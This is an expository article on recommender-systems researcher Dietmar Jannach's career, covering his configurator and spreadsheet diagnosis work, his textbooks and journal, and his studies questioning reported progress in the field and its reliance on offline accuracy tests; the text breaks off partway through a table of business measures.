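# Dietmar Jannach: career and work of a recommender systems researcher

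## Who is Dietmar Jannach, and how did his career develop?

Dietmar Jannach is a computer scientist at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. He studies recommender systems, the software that online services use to select or rank products, films, songs or news for each user. He is the main author of one of the field's most popular textbooks, and he and Li Chen of Hong Kong Baptist University founded the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) journal on recommender systems. He is also one of the field's more persistent critics. From 2019 onwards, he and various co-authors argued that much of the field's reported progress is unproven. In 2020, he and Christine Bauer accused the field of the "McNamara fallacy", the habit of deciding only by what is easy to measure.

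The page *Dietmar Jannach* on the bibliographic service CSAuthors lists at least 317 of his papers from 1999 to 2025. The earliest are about software that checks whether the parts of a product fit together, not about recommendation. He moved from that work to his later scepticism by way of a company that sold advice software to online shops.

### How recommender systems work and how researchers test them

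In a summer-school lecture, Jannach (2017), in *Recommender Systems*, illustrated the field's standard problem with the ratings below, which five users gave to five items on a scale from 1 to 5. Each column belongs to one user:

| | Alice | User1 | User2 | User3 | User4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Item2 | ? | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Item3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Item4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
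| Item5 | ? | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Researchers call the task of filling in the question marks matrix completion. One simple method is to find the user whose ratings are closest to Alice's. That is User2, who gave 4, 4 and 3 where Alice gave 5, 4 and 4. User2 liked Item5 very much, so the system recommends it to Alice. Methods that rely on the opinions of similar people are called collaborative filtering. Content-based methods instead use the properties of items to recommend more of what Alice has already liked. Knowledge-based methods use rules to match products to the needs she states. Hybrid systems combine these approaches.

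Nobody knows what Alice would have given Item5, so researchers test a method on ratings they do know. In an offline experiment, which uses recorded data and no live users, they hide some of these ratings, let the algorithm predict them and measure its errors. Suppose a researcher hides the 4 that Alice gave Item3, the 3 that User3 gave Item2 and the 1 that User4 gave Item5. A crude method predicts each hidden rating from the average of the item's remaining ratings, which gives 3, 3 and 4. The errors are 1, 0 and 3, so the mean absolute error is 4/3, or about 1.33. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is √((1 + 0 + 9)/3), or about 1.83. It is higher because squaring the errors gives the largest one more weight.

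Both numbers measure how accurately an algorithm predicts the hidden choices. Other accuracy measures are based on the list a user would see rather than on the exact ratings. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user liked, and recall is the share of items the user liked that were recommended.

An RMSE of 1.83 means little without a baseline, which is an existing method to compare against. In this example, the baseline is the average, and the new method copies the rating of the most similar user, judged by the mean difference over the items that both have rated. The new method predicts 4, 1 and 5, which are off by 0, 2 and 4. Its RMSE is about 2.58, so the more personal method does worse than the average, whose RMSE is 1.83. Three ratings are too few to prove anything, but the example shows how much can depend on which baseline a researcher picks.

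Researchers embraced this kind of contest. In 2006 the film service Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut its own system's prediction error by 10 per cent, and the competition ran until 2009. Jannach says it further boosted research on matrix completion, which was still the predominant approach in 2017, with hundreds of papers a year.

Two other kinds of test involve people using a system. In a user study, participants try out a system and show, through their answers or their behavior, how well it serves them. In an A/B test, the operator of a live service randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. Both cost more than an offline experiment, and few university researchers have the live service that an A/B test needs. Jannach expressed his doubts about offline experiments in *Recommender Systems* (2018), the abstract for a talk in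 Dublin, where he promised to explain why accurate rating predictions do not necessarily produce the most useful recommendations.

### Configurators and their faults

Jannach earned his doctorate at Klagenfurt in 2001. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Dietmar Jannach*, his dissertation was titled "Integration of Consistency-based Diagnosis and Configuration".

Configuration means assembling a product, such as a personal computer or a telephone exchange, from a catalogue of parts under rules about which parts go together. A large product can have thousands of components. The program that assembles it is called a configurator, and its rules make up its knowledge base. Jannach worked on such systems with a small group of people who reappear throughout his career. Gerhard Friedrich had earlier managed the department for configuration and diagnosis systems at Siemens Austria,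 according to TU Wien CAIML's *Gerhard Friedrich*. Alexander Felfernig and Markus Zanker also took doctorates at Klagenfurt, Zanker in 2002 with a thesis on configuration problems spread over several systems. From 1999 to 2003 Jannach was also a principal investigator in CAWICOMS, a project with European Commission funding that studied how to configure products whose parts come from several suppliers.

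Errors in configuration knowledge bases often arise when someone adds a new part and forgets to change an old rule. In a 2000 conference paper, *Consistency-based Diagnosis of Configuration Knowledge Bases*, Jannach, Felfernig, Friedrich and a fourth colleague showed how to automate the search for the faulty rule. Their example is a PC motherboard with three rules. Rule 1 requires one of two chipsets on any board with a 486 processor. Rule 2 allows only chipset 2 with a 586 processor. Rule 3 allows only chipset 1 on any board, and is left over from before chipset 2 came on the market.

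An engineer tests the rules with a product that should work, a board with one processor of each type. The configurator rejects it because rules 2 and 3 contradict each other on such a board. Dropping either rule removes the contradiction, so this test does not show which one is wrong. The engineer therefore adds a product that should fail, the same board with chipset 1. If the engineer drops rule 2, rules 1 and 3 together force chipset 1 onto the board. No extra rule can then allow the first product and still forbid the second, so rule 2 has to stay and rule 3 is the faulty one.

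For bigger knowledge bases, the four authors adapted an algorithm by the logician Raymond Reiter. It collects the sets of rules that clash with a good example, then looks for the smallest group containing at least one rule from each set. Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues (2004) presented the work again in *Consistency-based diagnosis of configuration knowledge bases*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

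The conference paper also describes using the method when the rules are correct but the customer's wishes can't all be met. The same search can then find which wishes have to be given up. A good shop assistant does much the same thing, and Jannach spent the next few years on software that did it online.

### Selling cigars with rules

Jannach writes in *Dietmar Jannach*, the CV on his university's website, that he co-founded a startup and worked there from 2003 to 2008, first as technical director and later as managing director. He doesn't name the company there, but he lists talks on "Interactive Sales Advisory" for ConfigWorks GmbH in those same years, along with several research projects on its behalf, so the startup was probably ConfigWorks. He stayed involved with the university throughout and ran its computer science programme from 2006 to 2008.

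The software was Advisor Suite, a kit for building online sales advisers, which Jannach (2004) described in *ADVISOR SUITE A knowledge-based sales advisory system*. The customer answers questions over about seven to fifteen pages, and later questions depend on earlier answers, so that a novice never faces an expert's vocabulary. If-then rules then filter the catalogue. One rule might keep only products that cost no more than the customer's limit plus 10 per cent. If no product satisfies all the rules, the program relaxes them one at a time, starting with those the shop's expert gave the lowest priority, until enough products are left. It ranks these products by how well they serve interests such as economy or prestige. It then explains the proposal, including which rules it relaxed, and the customer can insist on a rule and run the search again.

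This approach doesn't need ratings from many users, so it works for a new customer or a new product. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, but Jannach reported that twenty to thirty questions and a few dozen rules were enough in most domains, and that a first version usually took a few workshop days.

One of these advisers was Mortimer, which an online shop for premium cigars introduced in May 2003. In their 2006 paper *Knowledge-Based Sales Advisory*, Jannach and Zanker reported how the shop's sales changed. The shop carried about 115 cigars from 18 manufacturers. Customers had bought famous makes like Cohiba and Montecristo before Mortimer, but afterwards lesser-known cigars entered the top ten. One was the Juan Lopez Petit Coronas, which Mortimer recommended to people with no smoking experience because of its taste and smoking time.

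This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from people with a product to sell. Prices and assortment hardly changed between 2002 and 2004, which strengthens the evidence. But customers could use Mortimer without logging in, so the researchers could not connect a conversation with a purchase, and the correlation between clicks on recommended cigars and additional sales stayed below 0.4. They also had no comparison group of customers who shopped without Mortimer in the same months, which an A/B test would have given them.

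Jannach and Zanker recognized the problem, though, and their criticism of other people's evidence matters more for Jannach's later work. They wrote that most published experiments measured predictive accuracy on historical data. A system meant to turn visitors into buyers needs more than that. For them, the only appropriate test of its effect on shopping was one in which users "actually spend their own money". They also thought that many companies would not adopt such systems until somebody could show them a return on the investment. Jannach therefore already doubted offline experiments in 2006, more than a decade before he became known for it, and his doubts began as much from business concerns as from scientific ones.

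### Dortmund, spreadsheets and the textbook

In 2008 Jannach left the company to become a full professor of computer science at TU Dortmund in Germany, where he stayed until 2017. He continued his work on finding faults, now applying the method to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is a program, and its formulas can serve the same role as the rules in a configurator. The user points to a cell with a wrong value and states the correct one. The software then searches for the smallest sets of formulas that could have caused the error.

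The state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the European Union funded a first project, the "Excel Quality Suite", from 2011 to 2014. A joint project with TU Graz and Klagenfurt followed from 2015 to 2018, and Jannach led a third, again with Graz, from 2019 to 2022. By then he and his co-authors were also writing about the risks of users relying too much on such tools. His spreadsheet work is less well known than his work on recommenders, but it continued alongside that work for more than ten years.

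The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists six doctoral students of Jannach's at Dortmund, the last three of whom finished after he had left. Thomas Schmitz wrote with him about spreadsheets. Lukas Lerche, Iman Kamehkhosh, Michael Jugovac and Malte Ludewig wrote with him about recommender systems, often for shopping or music.

Cambridge University Press published *Recommender Systems: An Introduction* in 2010. Jannach is the first author, followed by Zanker, Felfernig and Friedrich, all from the old configuration group in Klagenfurt. The first part covers collaborative, content-based, knowledge-based and hybrid methods, followed by explanations, evaluation and a case study on recommending games for mobile phones. The second part covers subjects that were newer at the time, such as attacks on recommender systems using false ratings, and the psychology of online buying.

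The book gives knowledge-based recommendation a full chapter, putting it on a level with the collaborative methods that dominated research then and still do. This is perhaps because the four people who wrote it had built sales advisers. Students who start with this book therefore learn early that a recommender may need to ask people what they want. Japanese and Chinese translations followed, according to the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano's *Curriculum Vitae* of Zanker.

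Zanker is Jannach's longest-standing collaborator. They were writing together by 2000. Like Jannach, Zanker combined research with business, and he was managing director of a recommendation company until 2013. He has been a professor in Bolzano since 2016. That year he and Jannach, with Paul Resnick and Alexander Tuzhilin, published "Recommender Systems: Beyond Matrix Completion" in the ACM's magazine. Jannach based both his 2017 summer-school lecture and his Dublin talk on its argument.

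### Klagenfurt again, and a journal for the field

Jannach returned to Klagenfurt as a full professor in 2017 and has been deputy head of its Department of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity since January 2020. In March 2021 the University of Bergen in Norway appointed him "Professor II", an additional part-time chair. The appointment is connected to his role in a Norwegian research centre for responsible media technology.

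In 2023 he wrote a second introduction to the field, *Recommender Systems: A Primer*, this time with Pablo Castells of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. It is far shorter than the textbook and covers the classical problem, the main types of algorithms and testing methods. It also discusses topics that had received little attention in 2010, including biases in recommendations and the value of recommenders to the people and firms that use them.

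RecSys, the annual ACM conference on recommender systems, is the field's main meeting. Jannach has served on its programme committee since it began in 2007. He was programme chair of the fifth conference, in Chicago in 2011, and has sat on the steering committee since then. Some of his smaller roles at RecSys reflect his interests more closely. He co-organised workshops on the impact of recommender systems in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 he chaired the track on reproducibility, which concerns whether other researchers can obtain a paper's results from its published code, data and description.

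The journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* (TORS) grew out of the same circle. In the summer of 2020 Jannach read a blog post asking why there was no international journal on recommender systems, and he drafted a proposal for one. The steering committee backed it late that year. He and Li Chen revised it with much advice from colleagues, and the ACM accepted it a few weeks before RecSys 2021, where Jannach announced the journal. Until then, long papers on the subject had been spread across journals with broader scopes. *The “ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems” (ACM TORS) is revealed* (2021) said the journal would publish work on algorithms, and also evaluation methods, industry reports and reproducibility studies, which a field busy with new algorithms tends to neglect. Zanker, Castells and Bauer joined the first editorial board. The first issue appeared in March 2023, and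 Jannach and Chen were still the editors in 2026.

Jannach criticises RecSys, the main conference in his field, as an insider. He is an editor-in-chief, sits on the conference's steering committee and still publishes there. CSAuthors lists eight contributions by him in the 2025 RecSys proceedings, including a workshop and a competition.

### Awards

Jannach received the first award in his CV in 2006, during his company years, when the province of Carinthia, whose capital is Klagenfurt, gave him its advancement award for technical sciences. His other important awards are for papers, and they reflect his wide range of interests.

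Jannach twice won the prize for best paper of the year from *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction* (UMUAI), a journal on software that adapts to its users. The 2015 winner must be "What recommenders recommend", his only article in that year's volume. In it, he and three of his Dortmund students showed that algorithms with similar accuracy can recommend very different things, and that some concentrate heavily on items that are already popular. The 2020 winner could be any of four papers, on similar items, music playlists, recommendation within a single session, and systems that serve several parties at once. Jannach does not specify which one won.

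"Combining Spreadsheet Smells for Improved Fault Prediction" won an ACM Distinguished Paper Award at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2018. A "smell" is a feature of a spreadsheet, such as an overlong formula, that often accompanies errors, and Jannach and his five co-authors used machine learning to combine many smells into one prediction. In 2021, "Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices", which Jannach wrote with Mathias Jesse, won the award for best research-in-progress paper at the Pacific Asia Conference on Information Systems (PACIS).

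Jannach's most consequential award was the 2019 RecSys prize for best full paper, which he shared with Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and Paolo Cremonesi for "Are We Really Making Much Progress?" They found that simple older methods often beat the neural networks that researchers had recently presented as advances.

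## Why did he doubt the field's reported progress?

Almost every paper on a new recommendation algorithm contains a table in which the new method beats several older ones. If all these gains were real, they should accumulate over the years. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues examined a decade of such reported gains in search engine research and found that they had not accumulated. Ten years later Jannach asked much the same question about his own field, together with Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and Paolo Cremonesi of the Politecnico di Milano. Cremonesi had co-written a survey with Jannach in 2018. Ferrari Dacrema, the study's first author, has continued to work with Jannach on such studies.

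### The 2019 study

For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched by hand through the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four conferences: RecSys, SIGIR (on search), KDD (on data mining) and the Web Conference. They kept all 18 long papers that proposed a deep learning method (a neural network with several layers) for producing a ranked list of recommendations, so they could not be accused of picking out bad ones.

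A paper counted as reproducible if its authors' code ran with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available. The original split into training and test data also had to be available, or described in the paper well enough to recreate. If something was missing, the three wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. Of the 18 papers, 7 (39 per cent) counted as reproducible. RecSys had the lowest share, 1 of 7, compared with 3 of 4 for KDD, though these numbers are too small to rank the conferences.

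They then ran the seven methods again, on the original data and mostly with the original measures, and added baselines of their own. The simplest baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods look for similar users or similar items, as in the example with Alice and User2. Two other methods use a short random walk from a user to an item she chose, then to another user who chose it, then to one of that user's other items. They recommend the items the walk is most likely to reach.

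Even simple methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that a researcher must fix in advance, such as how many neighbours to consult. For each baseline and dataset, the three used a search program to test 35 combinations, using 5 to 800 neighbours, and kept the best. For the neural methods, they used the settings reported as best in the original papers.

Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than these simple ones. On data from the consumer site Epinions, a method called Collaborative Memory Networks ranked the hidden item among its top five in 42 per cent of cases. The list of popular items, which was the same for everybody, did so in 54 per cent.

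SpectralCF's authors had shared their own split of a film ratings dataset, on which their method beat the best baseline by about 50 per cent in recall. But the test set contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors made a new random split, SpectralCF's recall for lists of 20 fell just below that of a list of the most popular films. They asked SpectralCF's authors about this and received no explanation.

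The most influential of the seven was Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), from 2017, which many later papers used as a benchmark. On data from Pinterest, two of the simple methods beat it on every measure. It did much better on film ratings, placing the hidden film in its top five in 54.9 per cent of cases, against 49.2 per cent for the best simple method. But SLIM, a linear model from 2011, reached 55.9 per cent. Only one of the seven, Mult-VAE, consistently beat all the simple methods, by 10 to 20 per cent. Its lead over SLIM was at most 5 per cent and disappeared on one measure.

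*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study for a journal, which published it in 2021. It added papers from two more conferences, bringing the total to 26, of which 12 were reproducible. It also added stronger baselines, some of them linear models like SLIM and others based on matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers learned from the data. The simplest methods beat 8 of the 12 neural ones. With the stronger baselines included, only Mult-VAE remained clearly ahead, and only on one dataset.

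One of the added models, EASE, appeared in 2019, too late for any of the criticised researchers to use, but SLIM and the main matrix factorisation method, which dates from 2008, were available to all of them.

The journal version also compared training times. On the film ratings, NCF took four hours and SLIM took four minutes. EASE took about 12 seconds and was more accurate than NCF. Another neural method took almost five days and did worse on every measure than a matrix factorisation method that took four minutes. On a larger set of film ratings, however, the neural method Mult-VAE trained in 21 minutes, while SLIM took almost two hours.

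### How a weak baseline produces progress

Among the many faults they found, the one that struck the authors most was that researchers put great effort into tuning their own method and much less into tuning the baselines. An invented example shows what follows from this. A researcher hides one film from each of 1,000 users and counts how often a method puts the hidden film among its ten recommendations:

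| Method (all numbers invented) | Settings | Hidden films found |
|---|---|---|
| Old nearest-neighbour method | Default, 10 neighbours | 180 |
| Old nearest-neighbour method | Best of 50 tries, 200 neighbours | 260 |
| Neural method A | Best of 50 tries | 240 |
| Neural method B | Best of 50 tries | 250 |

The inventor of method A tries 50 settings for A but only the default for the old method. Her paper reports 240 for A and 180 for the old method, an improvement of a third. If she had also tried 50 settings for the old method, it would have beaten A by 20 films. A year later somebody invents method B. Researchers now regard A as the state of the art, so B only has to beat A, which it does by about 4 per cent. Without any cheating, the two papers show the score rising from 180 to 240 to 250, although the old method could have reached 260 all along.

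Researchers can also report only the measures that favour their method. Suppose a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of looking significantly better than its rival on any one measure. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point out that a researcher who tries ten measures has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one such result, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. This calculation treats the measures as independent, but accuracy measures tend to rise and fall together, so the real risk is probably smaller.

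Other mistakes were more obvious, such as when the code for several papers showed that researchers had checked results on the test data after successive rounds of training and reported the best round. This let the test data influence the method they were supposed to evaluate.

Jannach and Faisal Shehzad, who works with him in Klagenfurt, tested the effect of tuning directly in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023). They ran seven neural models on three datasets, first with arbitrary settings from the usual ranges and then after systematic tuning. They scored the models by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct items nearer the top of the list.

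| Dataset | Best untuned neural model | Worst tuned neural model | Best tuned neural model | Popularity list | EASE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.162 | 0.343 |
| Amazon (music) | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.086 |
| Epinions | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. The inventor of any of the seven models could therefore have shown it beating the six other recent models by tuning only that one. But the popularity list beat all the untuned models by a wide margin, so a researcher who included it would have noticed that something was wrong. Baselines in real studies are probably rarely this bad, because researchers tend to use default settings or values from earlier papers. The experiment proves that poor tuning can produce almost any ranking, but it doesn't measure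 how often this happens.

Shehzad and Jannach also checked what 21 papers from five 2022 conferences disclosed about tuning. Only two documented it in detail for all methods and datasets, and six gave no information about baseline tuning. None of the published code included the baselines. Shehzad and Jannach stressed that authors may tune without writing about it, and they admitted to similar gaps in their own earlier papers. Two years later, Berling and Svahn (2025) still described tuning as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

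### Predicting the next click

Jannach had seen something similar before 2019, when he and his doctoral student Malte Ludewig studied session-based recommendation, which predicts the next item for a visitor using only their clicks during the current visit. In 2016, Balázs Hidasi and colleagues had proposed GRU4Rec, a neural network that processes the clicks in order. In 2017, Jannach and Ludewig found that its first version did not beat a nearest-neighbour method, which finds past visits that resemble the current one and recommends other items from them.

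Later comparisons had similar results, according to a review in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025). In studies from 2020 and 2021, several newer neural models did not consistently beat simple ones. In 2024, Shehzad and Jannach found that session-based models built on graph neural networks, which treat clicks as links in a network, often performed worse than well-tuned nearest-neighbour methods.

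For their 2019 paper *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station*, Ludewig and Jannach also had 250 people use an online radio station that ran on one of five algorithms. Listeners rated the simpler algorithms about as highly as a neural network and Spotify's recommendations, or higher. But the simpler algorithms tended to play popular tracks, so they were less helpful for discovering music.

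Careless comparisons can also make neural methods look worse than they are. In 2023 Hidasi and Ádám Czapp examined six versions of GRU4Rec written by other people. Many lacked features of the original, and some scored far lower. This is a good reason to run the original authors' code, as Jannach and the Milan group did in 2019.

### The same test in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, diffusion models had become fashionable. These models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise that researchers have added to data step by step. Some recommender researchers treat a user's recorded choices as a noisy record of her taste and train a diffusion model to remove the noise. Benigni and his co-authors tested four papers on this idea from SIGIR 2023 and 2024. They ran each experiment ten times and compared the models with 18 baselines, trying up to 50 settings for each baseline.

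One diffusion model's score varied by up to 18 per cent between runs, yet all four papers had reported single numbers with no estimate of this variation. For each paper, at least one older method matched or beat the new one. Jannach and his co-authors also doubted that the approach suits the task, because a diffusion model can generate many plausible profiles for a user, while an offline experiment rewards one nearly fixed list. The researchers behind the four papers had restricted their models' ability to generate variety.

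The study appeared in Jannach's own journal in 2026. By then it ran to 69 pages and covered nine algorithms from the four papers, according to *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), a summary of that issue. Only 25 per cent of the reported results were fully reproducible. In the 2025 version, a reported result had to lie within one standard deviation of the average of the new runs. If scores follow a bell curve, an honest result from a single run would miss that range about a third of the time. If the final version kept this rule, the 25 per cent figure somewhat understates how reproducible the results were. The comparison with older methods doesn't depend on the rule. According to the abstract of the final version, *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (2026), well-tuned simpler methods beat even the scores printed in the original papers.

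Not everyone has given up on these models. *Eval4DiRec*, a 2026 framework for evaluating diffusion recommenders, still describes them as a promising field.

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, applied the 2019 procedure to systems that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as comparing products or just browsing. From 88 articles they selected 13 recent ones in leading conferences and journals. They could run the code of five, or 38 per cent, almost exactly the share in 2019. Each of the five models was less accurate than at least one traditional method.

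For one of the five, KGIN, the authors' split of a music dataset leaked data between the training and test sets, affecting 17,290 of 23,566 users. On a fashion dataset, KGIN took almost 33 hours to train and reached a recall of 0.102 for lists of 20. A nearest-neighbour method was ready in under two and a half minutes and reached 0.122.

The result for another model, IDS4NR, is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Its inventors designed it to recommend unfamiliar items as well as accurate ones. Shehzad and colleagues write that the simple methods beat it on accuracy and also on a score combining accuracy, coverage and novelty, but on film ratings they won only on accuracy. IDS4NR drew on a much larger part of the film catalogue than the baselines did. In the table of the paper's January 2025 version, its combined score for lists of five films is 0.43 or 0.45, depending on the variant,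 while the best baseline has 0.22.

### Small datasets and live services

The Netflix competition gave researchers 100 million ratings in 2006. In 2019, researchers commonly used datasets with only a few hundred thousand ratings, partly because complex models take so long to train and tune. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Anelli, Bellogín, Jannach and colleagues, 2022) compared a dozen algorithms under identical conditions and found that older methods performed best. But its largest dataset had little more than half a million interactions. Neural networks usually gain from more data, so these comparisons may miss the conditions where they perform best.

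Large companies do use deep learning for recommendations, and Shehzad and colleagues themselves cite YouTube and Netflix as successful examples. Harald Steck and colleagues reported in 2021 that deep learning at first brought Netflix no significant improvement over well-tuned older methods. It outperformed them only when Netflix added many other kinds of data to the record of who had watched what, and it then led to large improvements in live use as well. Most of the models that Jannach and his co-authors tested had little more than this kind of record to learn from.

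Such evidence can easily be used to support either simple or complex models, as a case from a home-improvement retailer shows. In 2023, Shehzad and Jannach cited it as a comparison after which the company chose complex models over simpler ones. In 2025, the intent-aware study listed it among reports that simple models work well, including in practice. Both descriptions may be fair, since a simple model can perform well even if the company chooses another.

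Jannach and his co-authors don't claim that neural networks are useless for recommendation. In the journal version of the 2019 study, they wrote that almost none of the problems are specific to deep learning and that readers should not take the paper as a criticism of it. The 2025 study of intent-aware models also cites independent work in which complex models beat carefully tuned baselines.

They also gave the older methods an advantage by tuning them themselves while relying, with one exception in the journal version, on the original authors' settings for the neural models. More tuning might have improved the neural models. Benigni and his co-authors answer that whoever proposes a new method has the burden of proof. That is a reasonable defense of the conclusion that the papers failed to prove an improvement, but it would not justify the stronger conclusion that the new methods are worse.

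### Has practice changed?

Researchers share more code than they used to. In *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025), Ferrari Dacrema and others examined ten papers on graph-based methods, nine of which came with code for at least the new model. They still found faulty data splits and leaks between training and test data. Other parts of the field share less code. In *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), Jannach and Zanker found a link to code in only 21 of 75 papers with offline experiments.

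RecSys has had a track for reproducibility papers, which check other people's research, since 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, studied all 51 papers that the track accepted up to 2025. They concluded that these papers had improved transparency and documentation but had done little to diversify methods, because they kept using the same few datasets, algorithms and test procedures.

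Jannach and Li Chen called for stricter standards in an editorial in the same issue of TORS as the diffusion study. They want researchers to treat the choice and tuning of baselines as part of the scientific contribution.

In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) doubt that technical reform of this kind will be enough. Their title refers to Xavier Amatriain's 2011 warning that the field was "doing it all wrong", and they argue that many of the failures he described persist in subtler forms. They acknowledge the workshops and evaluation frameworks that colleagues have set up since, but think researchers also need to reconsider what their work is for and whom it serves.

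## What does he think recommender systems should be judged by?

Jannach thinks researchers should first decide what good a recommender system is meant to do and only then choose how to measure it. Even if every researcher tuned every baseline, they would only learn which algorithm best predicts the user choices hidden from it, not whether better predictions help the people who use a recommender or the company that runs it. He developed this view from 2016 onwards with Gediminas Adomavicius of the University of Minnesota, and later stated it most sharply with Christine Bauer.

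### The McNamara fallacy

In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) criticize recommender systems research for relying too much on accuracy in offline experiments, which is easy to measure. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense who is said to have relied too much on easily obtained numbers during the Vietnam War.

They argue that researchers rely almost entirely on accuracy in offline experiments, and that accuracy often fails to predict how well a system will do with real users. If both are true, nobody can tell from the published papers whether the work leads to better recommenders.

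To see how common the habit is, they scanned the 2018 and 2019 proceedings of two general conferences on artificial intelligence, AAAI and IJCAI, and found 117 papers on recommender systems. More than 92 per cent relied on offline experiments alone. A handful added a user study, and a few others very briefly reported an A/B test. Even at RecSys, which explicitly invites research on users, almost three in four papers relied on offline experiments alone.

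It is harder to show that accuracy is a poor guide. A more accurate machine translation system is usually a better one, but a recommender system can make accurate predictions that don't help the business using it. Suppose a shop's algorithm correctly predicts that a customer wants an item she would have bought anyway. The shop gains nothing by recommending it, and may even lose a sale, because the item takes the place of something she had never heard of. In *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, a handbook chapter, Jannach and Zanker (2022) give the example of a service that recommends the new Star Wars film to a Star Wars fan.

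Live services have produced similar surprises. In 2014, Florent Garcin and colleagues found that recommending the most popular articles on the news site swissinfo.ch worked best in offline tests but drew fewer clicks from real readers than recommending articles at random. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) cites eight studies in which the most accurate algorithm offline did not do best with users, and three in which the offline results were a good guide. Jannach co-wrote one study in each group. Eleven studies are not many, and surprising results are probably easier to publish, so it is hard to say how often offline accuracy is misleading.

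Jannach and Bauer's conclusion holds without an exact figure, though. They accept that accurate predictions matter, but a researcher who improves accuracy by a few per cent doesn't know whether any user would notice. Jannach, Sar Shalom and Konstan had already pointed out in *Towards More Impactful Recommender Systems Research* (2019) that company tests rarely help, because companies tend to compare very different methods, such as a machine learning model and a list of popular items, while academics often compare two variants of the same model.

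According to Jannach and Bauer, colleagues at conferences mostly know all this already, but say that they would need a real system or that user studies are difficult. Critics of user studies add that the situation is artificial and that the participants may not resemble real customers. Jannach and Bauer admit these limits, but reply that other sciences have developed experimental designs and statistics that reduce such problems or at least show how large they are. Researchers can also use ready-made questionnaires, one of which Li Chen helped to write, or simulate many users over a long period. Adomavicius and three colleagues ran such a simulation and found that a system seems to become less useful as people rely on it more.

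Jannach and Bauer would keep offline experiments, which are inexpensive and which anyone can repeat, but would use them to answer different questions. For example, a researcher can find out which of two algorithms recommends more bestsellers. Which algorithm is better then depends on the shop, because some shops want to sell more bestsellers and others don't. Jannach and Bauer are also wary of the formulas that many researchers now use to score lists for novelty or diversity, unless a user study has shown that people find the higher-scoring lists more diverse.

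These are good suggestions, but they don't remove the reasons so few researchers follow them. Jannach and Bauer themselves say that reviewers ask fewer questions about the method when a paper uses a standard offline experiment. Someone who runs a user study has to recruit participants and defend a new design, and may still find the paper harder to publish.

### From a goal to a measure

Jannach and Adomavicius (2016), in *Recommendations with a Purpose*, had already proposed a way to choose measures. Their framework has four layers, and each layer depends on the one above it. Jannach and Bauer later worked it through for a music service that wants its customers to renew their subscriptions:

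| Layer | Question | Answer for the music service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Why run a recommender at all? | To secure long-term profit through renewed subscriptions |
| Purpose | What should it change? | Subscribers should use the service more |
| Computational task | What must the algorithm do? | Mix familiar and new music that the listener will probably like |
| Evaluation | How can anyone tell whether it works? | Offline: accuracy and novelty. User study: whether people take up the recommendations and would use the system again. A/B test: streaming activity and length of sessions |

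An algorithm that plays only artists the listener already loves may well be very accurate, because people return to their favourites. But the task in the third row also requires new music, so the researcher has to measure novelty as well. A novelty score doesn't measure whether listeners enjoyed the new artists, so the evaluation includes a user study. An A/B test then shows whether subscribers listen more, but not whether they renew, which is the goal and is hard to measure. At Netflix, so few customers cancel that the company struggles to trace a change in cancellations to a change in the algorithm.

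The layers also help interpret numbers that can mean opposite things. When a bug made Microsoft's search engine Bing worse during a test, searches per user rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Similarly, a listener who discovers an artist she loves may leave the list of recommendations at once to play the artist's albums, and so click on fewer recommendations than someone who finds nothing he likes.

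Jannach and Adomavicius describe consumers' goals and purposes separately from those of providers, because they can conflict. A film service wants people to keep watching, but more watching does not necessarily make them more satisfied. The framework shows such conflicts but has no rule for whose goal should take priority. To decide that, Jannach and Adomavicius recommend borrowing from economists, who have long studied how to balance the interests of buyers and sellers.

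### What companies measure

Jannach and his former student Michael Jugovac reviewed published reports on recommenders in live use. They found five kinds of business measure:

| Measure | A reported result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | YouTube: over 200 per cent more than with a list of the most viewed videos | Clickbait also raises it |
| Adoption and conversion, such as watching a film or booking a room after a recommendation | Booking.com: 4.4 per cent more conversions than with its existing system | The customer might have done so anyway |
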